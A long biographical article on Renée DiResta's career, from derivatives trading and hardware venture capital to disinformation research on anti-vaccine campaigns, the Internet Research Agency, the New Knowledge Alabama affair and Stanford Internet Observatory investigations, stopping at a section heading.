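# Renée DiResta's career: from trading and venture capital to disinformation research

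## Computer science, Wall Street and hardware start-ups, up to 2015

Renée DiResta is an American researcher of online propaganda and an associate research professor at Georgetown University. She graduated from Stony Brook University in 2004 and then traded derivatives at Jane Street, a New York trading firm, until 2011. From June 2011 to December 2014 she worked at O'Reilly AlphaTech Ventures (OATV), a venture capital firm in San Francisco, and after that at Haven, a start-up that ran an online market for space on cargo ships. By October 2018 she was director of research at New Knowledge, a company that studied manipulation on social media. According to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Renee DiResta*, she was technical research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a programme on the abuse of online platforms, from 2019 to 2024. She joined Georgetown in October 2024.

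DiResta is best known for her work on disinformation, which is a deliberate, coordinated effort to deceive. Misinformation is false content that people spread without intending to deceive. In *Renée DiResta erforschte Verschwörungen*, by the German journalist Reinboth, DiResta gives the example of a Californian mother who fears vaccine injuries and passes on false claims about them that she believes. An influence operation is an organised campaign, often by a state and often through fake accounts, to shape what a public believes or does. The content need not be false. A foreign agency that reposts accurate news from invented American accounts still deceives its readers about who is posting it.

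### Stony Brook and the CIA internship

Stony Brook University's *Three Computer Science Grads Among Stony Brook's 40 Under Forty Honorees* confirms that DiResta, class of 2004, earned a bachelor of science in computer science and political science. She told the podcast host Kabaservice (2024), in *The online misinformation epidemic, with Renée DiResta*, that she spent five years as an undergraduate and took two minors, one of them in Russian. The Resolution Project, a youth leadership non-profit, lists a minor in globalization studies, presumably the other one.

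During those years she was also an intern at the CIA. She told Kabaservice that she worked there in the summers from 1999 to 2004 and then decided not to stay. In a 2023 post, *Fiction vs Reality*, DiResta described the internship as an undergraduate student fellowship that ended in 2004, and wrote that she had had no affiliation with the CIA since. Reinboth reports that she mostly cleaned up data and never held a permanent post there. The Resolution Project describes her in grander terms as "a technology specialist and developer for the federal government", which probably refers to the same summers, though it names no agency. The details seem to come from DiResta herself and have stayed consistent, including after critics such as Public, in *Why Renee DiResta Leads The Censorship Industry*, began to treat the internship as a hidden tie to intelligence.

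### Jane Street

DiResta had taken the law school admission test and meant to apply, but she got a job at Jane Street instead. She told Kabaservice that her first task was to write code that scraped data from Bloomberg terminals, which traders use to follow the markets, because no ready-made software interface yet supplied it. She disliked writing code and preferred applied mathematics, and trading involved plenty of it.

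Her later biographies describe her as an equity derivatives trader and market maker. An equity derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of one or more shares. An option, for example, gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a fixed date. A market maker continuously offers to buy and sell such contracts and makes money from the difference between the two prices, called the bid-ask spread.

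In a hypothetical example, a trader thinks an option is worth about $2.00, so she offers to buy at $1.98 and sell at $2.02. If one customer sells her 1,000 options and another buys them, she makes $40 without having to predict the share price. But if the first customer sold because he knew of bad news, and the option drops to $1.80 before a buyer turns up, she loses $180, four and a half times what she would have made.

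She has two partial defences. She can hedge by selling shares short. If the option moves 50 cents for every dollar the share moves, she sells 500 shares short against her 1,000 options, and small moves in the share roughly cancel out. She can also widen the spread, say to $1.90 and $2.10, so that each trade pays her more for the risk of dealing with someone better informed. But then her customers go to a rival who quotes $1.95 and $2.05.

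The Resolution Project describes the job differently, as trading international equities and exchange-traded funds (ETFs). An ETF holds a basket of securities, and its own shares trade on an exchange. If a fund's shares sell for $50.10 while the basket is worth $50.00, a trader can sell the shares, buy the basket and keep the ten cents, less costs. When the basket holds foreign shares, its value is partly a guess, because a fund of Japanese companies, for example, trades in New York while the Tokyo exchange is closed. The two descriptions of the job are compatible, since a trader can easily work with both kinds of security or move from one to the other over several years.

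Sources differ on how many years DiResta worked on Wall Street. She told Kabaservice eight, her website gives seven, and the biography attached to a blog post by DiResta (2011), from a few months after she left, gives six and a half. She graduated in 2004 and started at OATV in June 2011, so eight is too many, but six and a half to seven fits.

Little else is publicly known about her work at the firm, and no one has published her positions or her results. Jane Street describes itself in *What we do* as one of the world's largest market makers, trading on more than 200 electronic exchanges and other venues, but that is the company today.

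### O'Reilly AlphaTech Ventures

In 2011 DiResta moved from New York to San Francisco and from trading to seed-stage venture capital, which means investing in start-ups at the very start in exchange for a share of the company. Even one large success may not cover a fund's losses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fund puts $500,000 into each of ten companies for 10% apiece. Nine fail, and the tenth sells for $50 million after later investors have diluted the fund's stake to 6%. The fund gets back $3 million on the $5 million it invested. To make a profit, it needed a much bigger success or a second one, and it had to choose all ten companies when they had almost nothing to show.

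OATV was a venture capital firm associated with O'Reilly Media, the technology publisher. O'Reilly (2007) announced OATV's first fund, of $51 million, to back the hobbyists and early adopters whom the publisher called "alpha geeks". Its first investments included Instructables, a site where people share do-it-yourself projects, and Chumby, which made a small open Wi-Fi device. OATV made both investments four years before DiResta joined.

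The best dates for her own time there come from her LinkedIn profile, which the database LittleSis copied in *Renee DiResta has/had a position (Former Principal) at O'Reilly AlphaTech Ventures*. She was an associate from June 2011 to May 2013, then a principal until December 2014, a total of three years and seven months that later biographies round up to four years. She wrote that she met founders, evaluated investments, built financial models and advised the fund's companies on pricing and growth. She named robotics, connected devices, logistics and manufacturing as her main interests. She also wrote that she supported all of the firm's deals but named none, so she can't be credited with a particular investment.

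In her 2011 post, DiResta explained why investors avoided hardware. Like a software company, a hardware company needs a good idea and a capable team, but it must also manage a production chain, inventory and product safety. Investors wanted to hold a working device before investing, but founders needed their money to build one. Kickstarter, where the public pays in advance for products that do not yet exist, let founders raise the money without giving up shares or taking on debt. Advance orders were also better evidence of demand than survey answers.

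Two years later, DiResta (2013) pointed out in *Maker Pro Newsletter, Special Edition* that although everyone in Silicon Valley agreed hardware was booming, hardly anyone had data. She gathered some from AngelList, a site where start-ups look for investors, and from a service that tracked Kickstarter projects.

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 (part of year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware companies that opened a funding round on AngelList | 94 | 267 | 259 |
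| Hardware companies that closed a round | 25 | 96 | 46 |
| Hardware projects on Kickstarter | 121 | 248 | 365 |
| Money for those projects | $2.6 million | $9.8 million | $22.7 million |
| Hardware as a share of all Kickstarter projects | 0.46% | 0.59% | 1.57% |

She cautioned that part of the rise might only reflect the growing popularity of AngelList and Kickstarter, and that some projects were mislabelled. The last row partly addresses the first concern, because hardware grew faster than Kickstarter did. She understated the fall in the proportion of funding rounds that closed, calling it a "slight dip" when it had halved, from 36% in 2012 to 18% in 2013. This was probably because her figures stopped in mid-July, when companies that had opened a round in June had barely had time to finish it.

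By May 2014 she had figures for all of 2013. At a San Francisco conference that The Register covered in *Launching a hardware startup?* (2014), she said hardware projects had raised $46.6 million on Kickstarter that year, or 9.94% of everything the site raised, up from 2.43% in 2011. She counted 1,531 hackerspaces (shared workshops for hobbyists) around the world and listed 3D printers at $200 to $324. She also advised founders to consider factories in Mexico, where by her figures labour had become cheaper than in China. Her reasons included the cost of shipping a 40-foot container across the Pacific.

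### Haven

DiResta next went into container shipping with Haven, which the Women Who Tech page *Renee DiResta* describes as an online platform for buying and selling ocean freight capacity. The page also mentions her interest in making private markets more liquid and transparent. The move was a fairly natural one for a former market maker. Haven later sold software that food and commodity companies use to manage their shipments, and FourKites, another logistics company, eventually bought Haven.

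Accounts of her rank at Haven differ. Women Who Tech listed her as vice president of business development, the title she also used in 2015. The podcast Story in a Bottle (2016) introduced her as "Founder and Director of Marketing", and Long Lead, in *The machinery of modern propaganda*, called her a start-up co-founder. On her own website, DiResta says only that she was "part of the founding team". The University of Colorado Boulder, in *Renée DiResta*, uses the same phrase and adds that she ran marketing and business development. This version is the safest, because it fits the vice president's title and a founder would have little reason to leave that role out of her own biography. While at Haven, she also became heavily involved in a campaign for stricter vaccination rules in California schools.

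### *The Hardware Startup* and *Hardware by the Numbers*

In June 2015 O'Reilly Media published *The Hardware Startup*, which came out of DiResta's investing years. Her co-authors, Brady Forrest and Ryan Vinyard, were leaders at Highway1, an accelerator that helps young companies get a product to market. DiResta, Forrest and Vinyard (2015) concede the old saying that "hardware is hard" but argue that founders face fewer obstacles than ever before, mainly because prototypes have become cheaper. Cheap circuit boards such as the Arduino and the Raspberry Pi, together with 3D printers, let a few people build a working model that once required a corporate laboratory. Small-batch manufacturing and crowdfunding help with the next steps.

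The chapters follow a product from idea to shop. Founders first test the idea, study the market and settle on a brand. Then they build prototypes, arrange manufacturing, and look for money from accelerators, crowdfunding and investors. Pricing and distribution, from direct online sales to big retail chains, come near the end, followed by a chapter on law. Branding comes surprisingly early because, as GeekWire explained in a review, a product on a shelf has no website beside it to show why it is better than the next one.

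In the extract *The validated learning process for building a hardware startup*, DiResta (2015) tells founders to test their idea on customers before they pay for tooling, the moulds and dies of mass production. The order matters because mistakes get more expensive as the company develops. Testing mostly means talking to other hardware founders, possible partners, mentors and a circle of early enthusiasts. Each prototype should then answer a question that the founders have written down beforehand. O'Reilly's *Prototyping*, an extract from that chapter, puts a cycle with an outside supplier at 2 to 10 weeks, so founders get only 5 to 26 attempts a year if each one waits for the last.

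One of the book's two dozen case studies is the first Apple mouse. According to GeekWire, the design firm IDEO began with physical models instead of computer drawings and made hundreds of forms before it found a shape that suited the hand. Cheap prototyping lets a company with little money use the same method.

DiResta's advice to founders on early enthusiasts is to identify the influencers in their network, approach each one personally, start the conversation themselves and keep it going until the group sustains it. Her later research dealt with people who did much the same for political ends.

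DiResta qualified the book's optimism in the same month. Cheaper prototypes lower the cost of starting a company, but they don't reduce the cost of factories, safety certificates or unsold stock. In *Hardware by the Numbers*, a free report for O'Reilly Media, DiResta (2015) found that hardware start-ups had levelled off in 2014 after two years of sharp growth. She also looked at where connected devices were selling, from wearables in health care to sensors that let insurers set prices based on a customer's actual behaviour. Her counts again came from AngelList because, as the report acknowledges in its opening chapter, no authoritative count of new hardware companies existed. They therefore had the same problem she had raised in 2013, since a slowdown on AngelList could mean fewer start-ups or only fewer start-ups that used AngelList.

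### The thread she sees in it

On her website, DiResta connects these jobs to her later research by saying she has always liked intense work with incomplete information and adversaries, in systems where "incentives and behavior interact in unexpected ways". When Kabaservice asked how finance had prepared her to study the internet, she gave a similar answer and added that she liked quantitative work, from collecting the data to advising on policy.

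Her account is convincing for Jane Street. A market maker has to ask why a stranger is so keen to sell, much as a researcher of fake accounts has to ask why so many strangers are suddenly saying the same thing. It fits OATV less well, since an investor and a founder mostly want the same outcome. She also gave this account when she already knew where her career had led. When Reinboth asked her in 2026 how she had come to study disinformation, she said it had happened by accident.

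## The vaccine campaign, New Knowledge and the Senate investigation, 2013 to 2019

DiResta began studying online propaganda through her own vaccine campaign. In 2013, while looking for a San Francisco preschool for her first child, she checked the schools' vaccination rates, which California publishes, and was alarmed by how low some were.

In a population with no immunity, one case of measles infects perhaps 15 other people. An outbreak shrinks only if each case infects fewer than one other person, so at least 14 in every 15 people, or 93%, must be immune. In a preschool class of 20, two unvaccinated children are enough to bring the rate below that.

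In December 2014 a measles outbreak began at Disneyland, and it infected more than 100 Californians. Two state senators responded with a bill, SB 277, to tighten school vaccination rules. DiResta, then working at Haven, co-founded Vaccinate California, a parents' group that campaigned for the bill. It became law in June 2015. The law made California the third state to ban all nonmedical exemptions, including religious ones, according to *Shouting at Each Other into the Void* (DeDominicis, Buttenheim and colleagues, 2020), a study of the online argument over the bill.

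### What Facebook recommended

The group had a Facebook page, and DiResta noticed that when she wanted to advertise to people interested in vaccines, Facebook's advertising tool suggested anti-vaccine keywords. Facebook also recommended anti-vaccine groups to people who had shown an interest in a pro-vaccine page.

DiResta (2018) later explained in *Of Virality and Viruses* how this could happen without anyone at Facebook intending it. The company earns money from advertisements, so it wants users to stay on the site, and its software promotes whatever keeps them there. Emotional stories about an injured child do this better than immunization statistics. Parents who refuse vaccines also have a reason to join a group, post in it every day and recruit others, while most parents vaccinate their children and think no more about it. A system that looks for active groups about vaccines will therefore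 mostly find those opposed to them. DiResta found the same pattern in Facebook's search results for "vaccine", which were almost all hostile, and in Google's autocomplete, which tended to follow the word with "causes autism".

She made these observations as a campaigner and hadn't audited the system. Only Facebook knew how many people saw such recommendations or acted on them. Her best example of harm is the Somali community in Minnesota, where immunization fell from 88% to 42% and a measles outbreak in 2017 infected more than 70 children. But activists had also held in-person meetings there for years, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to social media.

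### The Twitter analysis

DiResta and the data scientist Gilad Lotan gathered tweets about SB 277, counted each account's posts and mapped the connections between accounts. They found that a small number of accounts had produced much of the traffic, although the opposition to the bill looked enormous on Twitter. WIRED published their results in June 2015 under the headline "Anti-Vaxxers Are Using Twitter to Manipulate a Vaccine Bill".

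It is unclear exactly how small this group was, because published versions of the result conflict. In one, 0.6% of users produced 25% of the content. In another, 0.05% of accounts produced 26% of the tweets. The difference is too large to be due to rounding, though the figures might come from different sets of tweets. Posting was very concentrated in both versions, with the average heavy user posting about 55 times as much as the average other user in the first and about 700 times as much in the second.

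The opponents had also begun to talk less about autism and more about parental rights and "health freedom", which appealed to conservatives and libertarians who had no particular view on vaccines. The doctor who writes the blog Respectful Insolence had noticed the same change, and called the analysis excellent in *Twitter as an amplifier of antivaccine messages* (2015), posted a day after the article.

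The concentration of tweets in a few accounts doesn't alone show that those accounts were bots, meaning accounts that software runs. For *#SB277*, a separate university project, Corliss (2016) collected 133,755 tweets that mentioned the bill between late May 2015 and late April 2016, or about 400 a day on average. Ten people who each posted ten times a day could have written a quarter of them by hand. Accounts that post identical text at the same second, or that post around the clock, would be better evidence of automation. DiResta wrote in 2018 that anti-vaccine activists did run automated and partly automated accounts, but that they also organised real people to retweet and follow one another.

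The number of tweets also doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. The side that tweeted most lost the vote in Sacramento. But the analysis does show that a legislator who judged public opinion by the number of hostile tweets would have misjudged it.

### The move to New Knowledge

DiResta came to think that the methods she had seen in the vaccine debate would work for any determined group, including terrorists and governments. She became head of policy at Data for Democracy, a non-profit, and then took a full-time job as director of research at New Knowledge, a post she held by 1 August 2018. In the autumn of 2017, before she joined, the company's chief executive, Jonathon Morgan, had asked her for advice about a project in Alabama.

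New Knowledge was the trading name of Popily, which renamed itself Yonder after April 2019. It sold data security and online reputation management, so it had a commercial interest in clients taking disinformation seriously. That interest is relevant when assessing its staff's claims about the size of the threat.

### The testimony of 1 August 2018

The Senate Intelligence Committee, which had been investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election, invited DiResta to testify with four other outside experts. The official record is the committee's *Open Hearing on Foreign Influence Operations’ Use of Social Media Platforms* (2018).

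She described an influence operation as a series of steps. The organisers plan it on a message board, make and test their material on sites such as Reddit or YouTube, and then push it to the much larger audiences of Facebook and Twitter. If they can trick the software that picks trending topics, journalists may cover the story too. Search engines and recommendation systems then keep showing the material to new people at no further cost to the organisers.

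The Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian company that ran fake American accounts and pages, had followed this method from about 2013. Its content was mainly about race. DiResta estimated that only about 10% of it named a candidate, but that part was consistently hostile to Hillary Clinton. She expected future operations to move to smaller platforms and encrypted messaging, pass their material through real Americans, and use AI-generated video and audio.

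She made four recommendations:

- The government should act immediately to find and remove foreign influence campaigns, and educate the public, before the 2018 elections.
- It should update its doctrine on information operations, decide which agency was responsible, and pass laws that define and criminalise foreign propaganda, including propaganda about social issues and commercial industries.
- Platforms should face oversight, whether they regulated themselves or the government did it. The options included labels for automated accounts and limits on fake ones.
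- Security companies, researchers and the government should form formal partnerships and share information.

DiResta told the senators that disinformation was not "about arbitrating truth, nor is it a question of free speech". This is persuasive for fake accounts, since a platform can remove the account of a Russian employee posing as a Texan without judging anything the employee wrote. It is much less persuasive for her second recommendation, because a criminal law against propaganda on social issues would have to define propaganda, which is a question of free speech. Critics who accused her of promoting censorship later cited the testimony as evidence.

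### The report on the Internet Research Agency

In December 2018 the committee released two outside analyses of the IRA's work. DiResta was lead author of one, *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, written with Shaffer and other colleagues. It examined material that Facebook, Twitter and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had given the committee, much of which had never been public. New Knowledge added its own data from Reddit, Tumblr and Pinterest.

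| Platform | IRA accounts | Posts | Engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 81 pages | 61,483 | 76.5 million |
| Instagram | 133 accounts | 116,205 | 187.3 million |
| Twitter | 3,841 accounts | 10.4 million, about 6 million of them original | 72.8 million, original tweets only |
| YouTube | 17 channels | 1,107 | no figure |

Engagements are likes, comments, shares and similar reactions. In August, DiResta had told the committee that Facebook and Instagram together had 293 million engagements. The report's total is 264 million, perhaps because the team had by then removed more of the many duplicates in the companies' files.

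The team sorted pages and accounts by target audience, counted posts and engagements, and searched the text for candidates' names. They mapped which pages promoted which others. On Twitter, they compared posting times to find accounts that posted in sync, and they read the posts from election week day by day. They had to trust the platforms' judgment about which accounts were Russian, because the companies hadn't explained how they identified them. Twitter's list seems to have included a couple of real users.

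The IRA addressed three broad audiences: Black Americans, the right and the left. On Facebook, 30 pages aimed at Black Americans had 1.19 million followers, 25 pages aimed at the right had 1.45 million, and 7 aimed at the left had 689,000. The other 19 pages were nearly empty. On YouTube, 96% of the IRA's videos were about Black Lives Matter and police violence.

Most posts on these pages expressed pride in being Black, Texan, Christian or Muslim rather than discussing politics. They were meant to win the trust of people who would later see the occasional political post. Black Matters, for example, had a website, a podcast, 95 YouTube videos, Facebook stickers and accounts on the main social networks. It advertised for real American writers, photographers and lawyers, which made the operation harder to detect because some of the people working for it were who they said they were. Pages for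 Black audiences also shared a lot of material from authentic Black media, and the team found nothing comparable on the pages for the left or the right.

Accounts aimed at Black audiences mostly ignored the election until the last days, then told people to stay at home or vote for Jill Stein, the Green candidate. Some Twitter accounts falsely told people they could vote by text message. Right-wing pages supported Donald Trump from July 2015, warned that Clinton would steal the election and hinted that violence might be necessary.

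The effort the IRA put into an audience did not reliably predict how much that audience responded. Only two of the ten Facebook pages with the most engagement targeted Black Americans, while five targeted the right. The few pages aimed at the left had the most followers per page, about 98,000 compared with 40,000 for pages aimed at Black audiences.

The report's most surprising finding was how much the IRA used Instagram. The IRA posted almost twice as much there as on Facebook and got about 1,600 engagements per post, compared with 1,240 on Facebook. It also shifted more of its work to Instagram in 2017, when journalists were exposing its Facebook and Twitter accounts. Before the report, Facebook, which owned Instagram, had said little about it to Congress, and public discussion had centred on about $100,000 of Facebook advertisements.

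This doesn't mean that Instagram reached more people. About 40% of the Facebook engagements were shares, which showed posts to the sharers' friends, and Instagram had no equivalent button. Facebook estimated that IRA content reached 126 million people on Facebook and 20 million on Instagram, though DiResta and colleagues thought the Instagram figure was too low. They also warned that some of the Instagram likes might have come from click farms, businesses that sell fake engagement.

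One of the report's headline figures seems to be wrong. DiResta and her colleagues wrote that 11% of the content and 33% of the engagement concerned the election. But they counted about 686,000 election posts with 82 million engagements, and 6.5 million other posts with 246 million, so the election's share was 9.5% of posts and 25% of engagement. They apparently divided the election figures by those for the other posts instead of by the total. Election posts still drew more engagement per post than average, but by less than they claimed, and they acknowledged that Twitter accounted for most of the difference.

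### Whether the posts changed anyone's mind

Engagement counts don't measure changed votes. Someone who liked a post that said "Hillary for Prison" had probably already decided how to vote. DiResta and her colleagues said their data could not support a strong conclusion about the IRA's influence on the election. The platforms had withheld the text of users' comments and any record of how people found the pages, either of which would have helped.

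Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) came closer to an answer in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again shortly before the election, and a polling company recorded how the same people voted. They checked which IRA tweets could have appeared in each person's feed, and whether people whose feeds could have included more of these tweets had moved towards Trump.

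Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and voting for Trump. The estimated effect of people's actual exposure, compared with none, was a drop of 0.18 percentage points in Trump's vote, with a 90% interval from a drop of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. They also found no meaningful link between exposure and people's positions on issues or how far apart people thought the candidates were.

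The pattern of exposure helps to explain this. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of exposure, and people who called themselves strong Republicans saw about nine times as many IRA tweets as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average user had about 4 IRA tweets a day in their feed, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

The study is observational, so it can't prove that the tweets had no effect, and it covers only Twitter. DiResta and colleagues considered Twitter the shallower part of the operation, used mostly for quick reactions to the news, and thought the IRA had built closer relationships with its audiences on Facebook and Instagram. A study of those platforms might find something different. Still, Eady and colleagues point out that ordinary campaign advertising has very small effects too, and it would be odd if Russian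 memes worked much better. The report is most reliable as a description of what the IRA did, since nobody has measured the effect that its language of "information war" suggests.

### The Alabama affair

Within days of the report's release, two newspapers revealed that the head of New Knowledge had tried out similar methods on American voters during Alabama's special Senate election in December 2017. Doug Jones, the Democrat who defeated the Republican Roy Moore, said he was outraged and attached the articles to a complaint asking the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to investigate (Jones, 2019).

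The money came from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and reached New Knowledge through the firm American Engagement Technologies. New Knowledge set up a Facebook page that posed as the work of conservative Alabamians and endorsed Mac Watson, a write-in candidate who might take Republican votes from Moore. According to an internal report quoted by The New York Times, the project also included "an elaborate 'false flag' operation" that made Moore appear to have the support of Russian bots on Twitter.

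Morgan admitted to The Washington Post on 18 December 2018 that he had created a misleading page and spent less than $10 on retweets. He called it a small experiment not meant to affect the result. He told the Times that the Russian bot scheme "does not ring a bell" and that other people had written the internal report. Hoffman apologised and said he had not known about the project. Mikey Dickerson, who ran American Engagement Technologies, said he first learned of the false-flag tactics from a report in early 2018, according to Hope Not Hate's *Roll Tide* (2019).

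Morgan told the Post that he had acted as an individual researcher and not as head of New Knowledge. That doesn't fit well with what his company later told the Federal Election Commission. According to the commission's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2022), the company acknowledged that American Engagement Technologies had hired it for the project and that it had spent $10,536 on Facebook advertising, but it denied using Twitter in its Alabama work. The Times had put the whole budget at $100,000, a figure the company neither denied nor explained.

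The project probably didn't decide the election. Jones won by 21,924 votes, Watson received a few hundred, and the race cost about $51 million. People sometimes confuse the project with Dry Alabama, a second fake campaign that tried to link Moore to a ban on alcohol. The two shared some financial connections, but different activists ran Dry Alabama.

The Federal Election Commission voted 6–0 to dismiss the case in January 2022, according to its *MUR #7562*. Companies may not contribute to federal candidates, but the commissioners found too little evidence that Watson had raised or spent the $5,000 that would have legally made him a candidate. They also concluded that the company's main purpose was research and that the law did not cover its other spending. The decision concerned campaign finance, not the page's deception of its readers about who was behind it.

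DiResta was not yet working for New Knowledge when Morgan planned the project. She told the Times that he had asked her which online tactics would be worth testing, and that she understood he wanted to see how much sensational news could increase a Facebook page's audience. She knew that some Democrats wanted to "fight fire with fire" but said she disagreed. None of the articles or the FEC's findings shows that she helped run the page or knew that it would pose as a conservative one. But her remarks concern 2017, so it is unclear from them when she learned the rest. Morgan was her boss by August 2018 at the latest.

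Critics on both the right and the left used the affair against the Senate report. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate’s Outside Russia Investigators Tied To Russian Bot ‘False Flag’* stressed that the head of the firm behind the report had taken part in an election deception. The World Socialist Web Site (2018) went further and called the report an argument for mass censorship of the left, because many of the posts it cited concerned police violence and government spying.

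The accusation of hypocrisy against Morgan is fair, but it doesn't undermine the report's counts, because the platforms supplied the data and Morgan was not one of the eight authors. The charge of censorship has some basis. In its conclusion, the report criticizes American scruples about wrongly silencing someone for creating "a welcoming environment for malign groups". However, the posts came from Russian employees pretending to be Americans, and the report mainly proposed detecting foreign operations and giving researchers more data.

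The report's section on Twitter also contains an awkward passage, though neither critic needed it to make the case. In it, DiResta and colleagues mention an account that spread disinformation during Moore's campaign and speculate about whether Russia or some other adversary was behind it. Readers would have wanted to know that Morgan, the company's chief executive, had run a fake page in the same race, but he admitted this publicly only after the report was out.

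In 2019 DiResta left New Knowledge for the Stanford Internet Observatory, where she continued her work on Russian operations with a report on Russia's military intelligence service.

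## Research at the Stanford Internet Observatory, 2019 to 2024

The Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO) opened in June 2019, and DiResta joined it the same month. Its founder, Alex Stamos, had been Facebook's chief security officer during the Russian campaign of 2016. SIO studied how people misuse the internet to cause harm, proposed technical and policy responses, and trained students. Its subjects included disinformation, security breaches and terrorist propaganda, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Renee DiResta joins Stanford Internet Observatory*. SIO depended on foundation grants, unlike New Knowledge, which had sold its services to companies.

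DiResta managed SIO's research. Platforms often approached SIO when they suspected a coordinated campaign, according to Stanford University's *Society Needs to Adapt to a World of Widespread Disinformation*. Her team then studied how the organisers worked and which stories they spread, tried to infer their motives, and suggested policy changes to the platforms and governments.

### How an investigation works

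Most of these investigations began with data from a platform that had just removed a network of accounts. Others began with a lead, such as a journalist's question about an odd website. The researchers then looked for other accounts and sites that the same people ran.

A later case shows how this linking works. In 2026 a reporter asked DiResta about two news sites, one in Arabic and one in Farsi, that seemed to have ties to the Pentagon. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, DiResta (2026) describes finding version tags from a numbered series in the sites' code and tracing five more sites in the same series. Four of the seven used the same Google tracking container (a bundle of code that a site's owner controls from one account) as an older site that named US Central Command as its sponsor. Google's advertising records showed that General Dynamics Information Technology, a defence contractor, was paying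 to promote all seven.

Some of these clues are stronger than others. Anyone can imitate a page design, and someone who copies a page's code may copy its tracking container too. The advertising records are better evidence because Google had verified the advertiser. But DiResta cautioned that even these records don't prove who commissioned the sites or approved the articles.

Naming the organisation responsible is called attribution. Platforms can do this more easily than outsiders because they can see the internet addresses and browser data behind an account, which they rarely share. Outside researchers therefore often have to accept a platform's attribution or publish without one. SIO accepted a platform's attribution in its report on Russian military intelligence and published without one in its report on covert pro-American accounts.

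### Russian military intelligence

The Senate Intelligence Committee, which had commissioned the Internet Research Agency report, also requested the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Potemkin Pages & Personas*. DiResta was the lead author, according to Bangor Daily News' *Russians struggled to spread DNC files until WikiLeaks helped, report says* (2019). Facebook had given the committee 28 folders, each with the contents of at least one page, and attributed them all to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. DiResta's team worked out what the pages were for and followed their links to websites and invented authors elsewhere online.

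The IRA had made memes and sought large audiences on social media. The GRU mostly relied on what researchers call narrative laundering, which hides a story's origin by passing it through other publications. GRU officers set up a think tank or news site, published articles there under invented names, and used those names to offer the articles to real websites with similar politics. Other fake accounts then posted the articles on Twitter and Reddit. Readers who would have distrusted an unknown blog saw the story on a site they already read.

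The Inside Syria Media Center, which supported the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad, is the clearest example of an operation that looked insignificant on Facebook but spread through other websites. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *New White Paper on GRU Online Operations Puts Spotlight on Pseudo-Think Tanks* reports that the 5,367 posts on its Facebook page received an average of 0.1 likes, yet 142 other websites republished its articles. The number of websites doesn't show how many people read the articles. An American military law journal also cited an article on Crimea by a think tank the GRU had invented.

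The GRU also stole and leaked documents. For more than a month, it failed to interest the public in the files it had taken from Hillary Clinton's campaign, according to CyberScoop's *Russia’s GRU propped up fake media personas*. WikiLeaks gave the stolen Democratic files the audience that the GRU's own accounts lacked. After the GRU hacked the World Anti-Doping Agency, its Facebook posts again got little response, but WIRED and The Guardian covered the leak. These cases suggest that editors influenced a leak's success more than Facebook's moderators did.

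### Covert accounts that promoted the United States

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta, Facebook's owner, removed two overlapping networks of accounts that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. Both companies gave data to SIO and to Graphika, a company that maps social networks. Twitter's data initially covered 299,566 tweets from 146 accounts. Meta's covered 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts.

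Some of this material was overt. DiResta and Perrino (2022) recalled in *U.S. Influence Operations* that the team at first thought it had found the remains of the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, a set of foreign-language news sites that the US military had openly sponsored. The team then noticed a second cluster of accounts, which posed as independent news outlets or as private people with AI-generated faces. Some of the invented people shared links to the military's acknowledged sites, but the team could not establish that the same operators ran both the accounts and the sites.

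*Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, excluded the open accounts and mapped the audience of the covert ones. The researchers collected the 60,798 active Twitter accounts that followed at least one covert account, kept the 13,946 most closely connected to one another, and sorted these into communities. The map showed audiences in Iran, Afghanistan and the Arabic-speaking Middle East. It did not show a campaign in Central Asia, where few people use Twitter, and the researchers identified that one from its posts.

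The timing of posts was further evidence of coordination. Accounts in three of the four campaigns posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute. Someone posting by hand would do that about once in 60 posts, so the operators were almost certainly using scheduling software. Newsrooms schedule posts too, but supposedly unconnected private individuals don't usually post on the same schedule.

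Few people responded to the posts. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. But two Facebook videos reached hundreds of thousands of views, including one of an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert.

The researchers did not say who was responsible. In September a Pentagon spokesman confirmed a review of the military's psychological operations but would neither confirm nor deny that the accounts were the military's, according to AFP's *Is the Pentagon using Twitter for disinformation?* (2022). Two months later Meta linked the network to "individuals associated with the US military" in its *Third Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022).

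According to DiResta's website, the report led the Pentagon to re-evaluate parts of its strategy. This is broadly right, but the review had already begun. A senior defence official quoted in Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) said it started in late 2021, after complaints from Facebook, and intensified when the Stanford researchers published. Reuters also revealed that the military had used fake accounts to turn Filipinos against China's Sinovac vaccine and to tell Muslims that Chinese vaccines contained pork. The Pentagon later withdrew parts of a 2019 order that had let commanders bypass American ambassadors, and it restricted campaigns aimed at whole populations.

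DiResta and Perrino argued that the United States should not run fake accounts at all, because they damaged its credibility and achieved almost nothing. The Pentagon's contractors seem to have since solved the problem of ineffectiveness. The seven sites that DiResta examined in 2026 bought advertisements instead of inventing supporters, and their main accounts on X, formerly Twitter, had more than 67 million views. One of them, Entorno Diario, averaged about 247,000 views per post in Spanish, while its apparently unpromoted English version averaged 18. Most of the articles that she checked were accurate. But the sites mentioned their American government funding only vaguely, and their social media profiles didn't mention it, so most readers didn't know who was addressing them.

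### The Election Integrity Partnership

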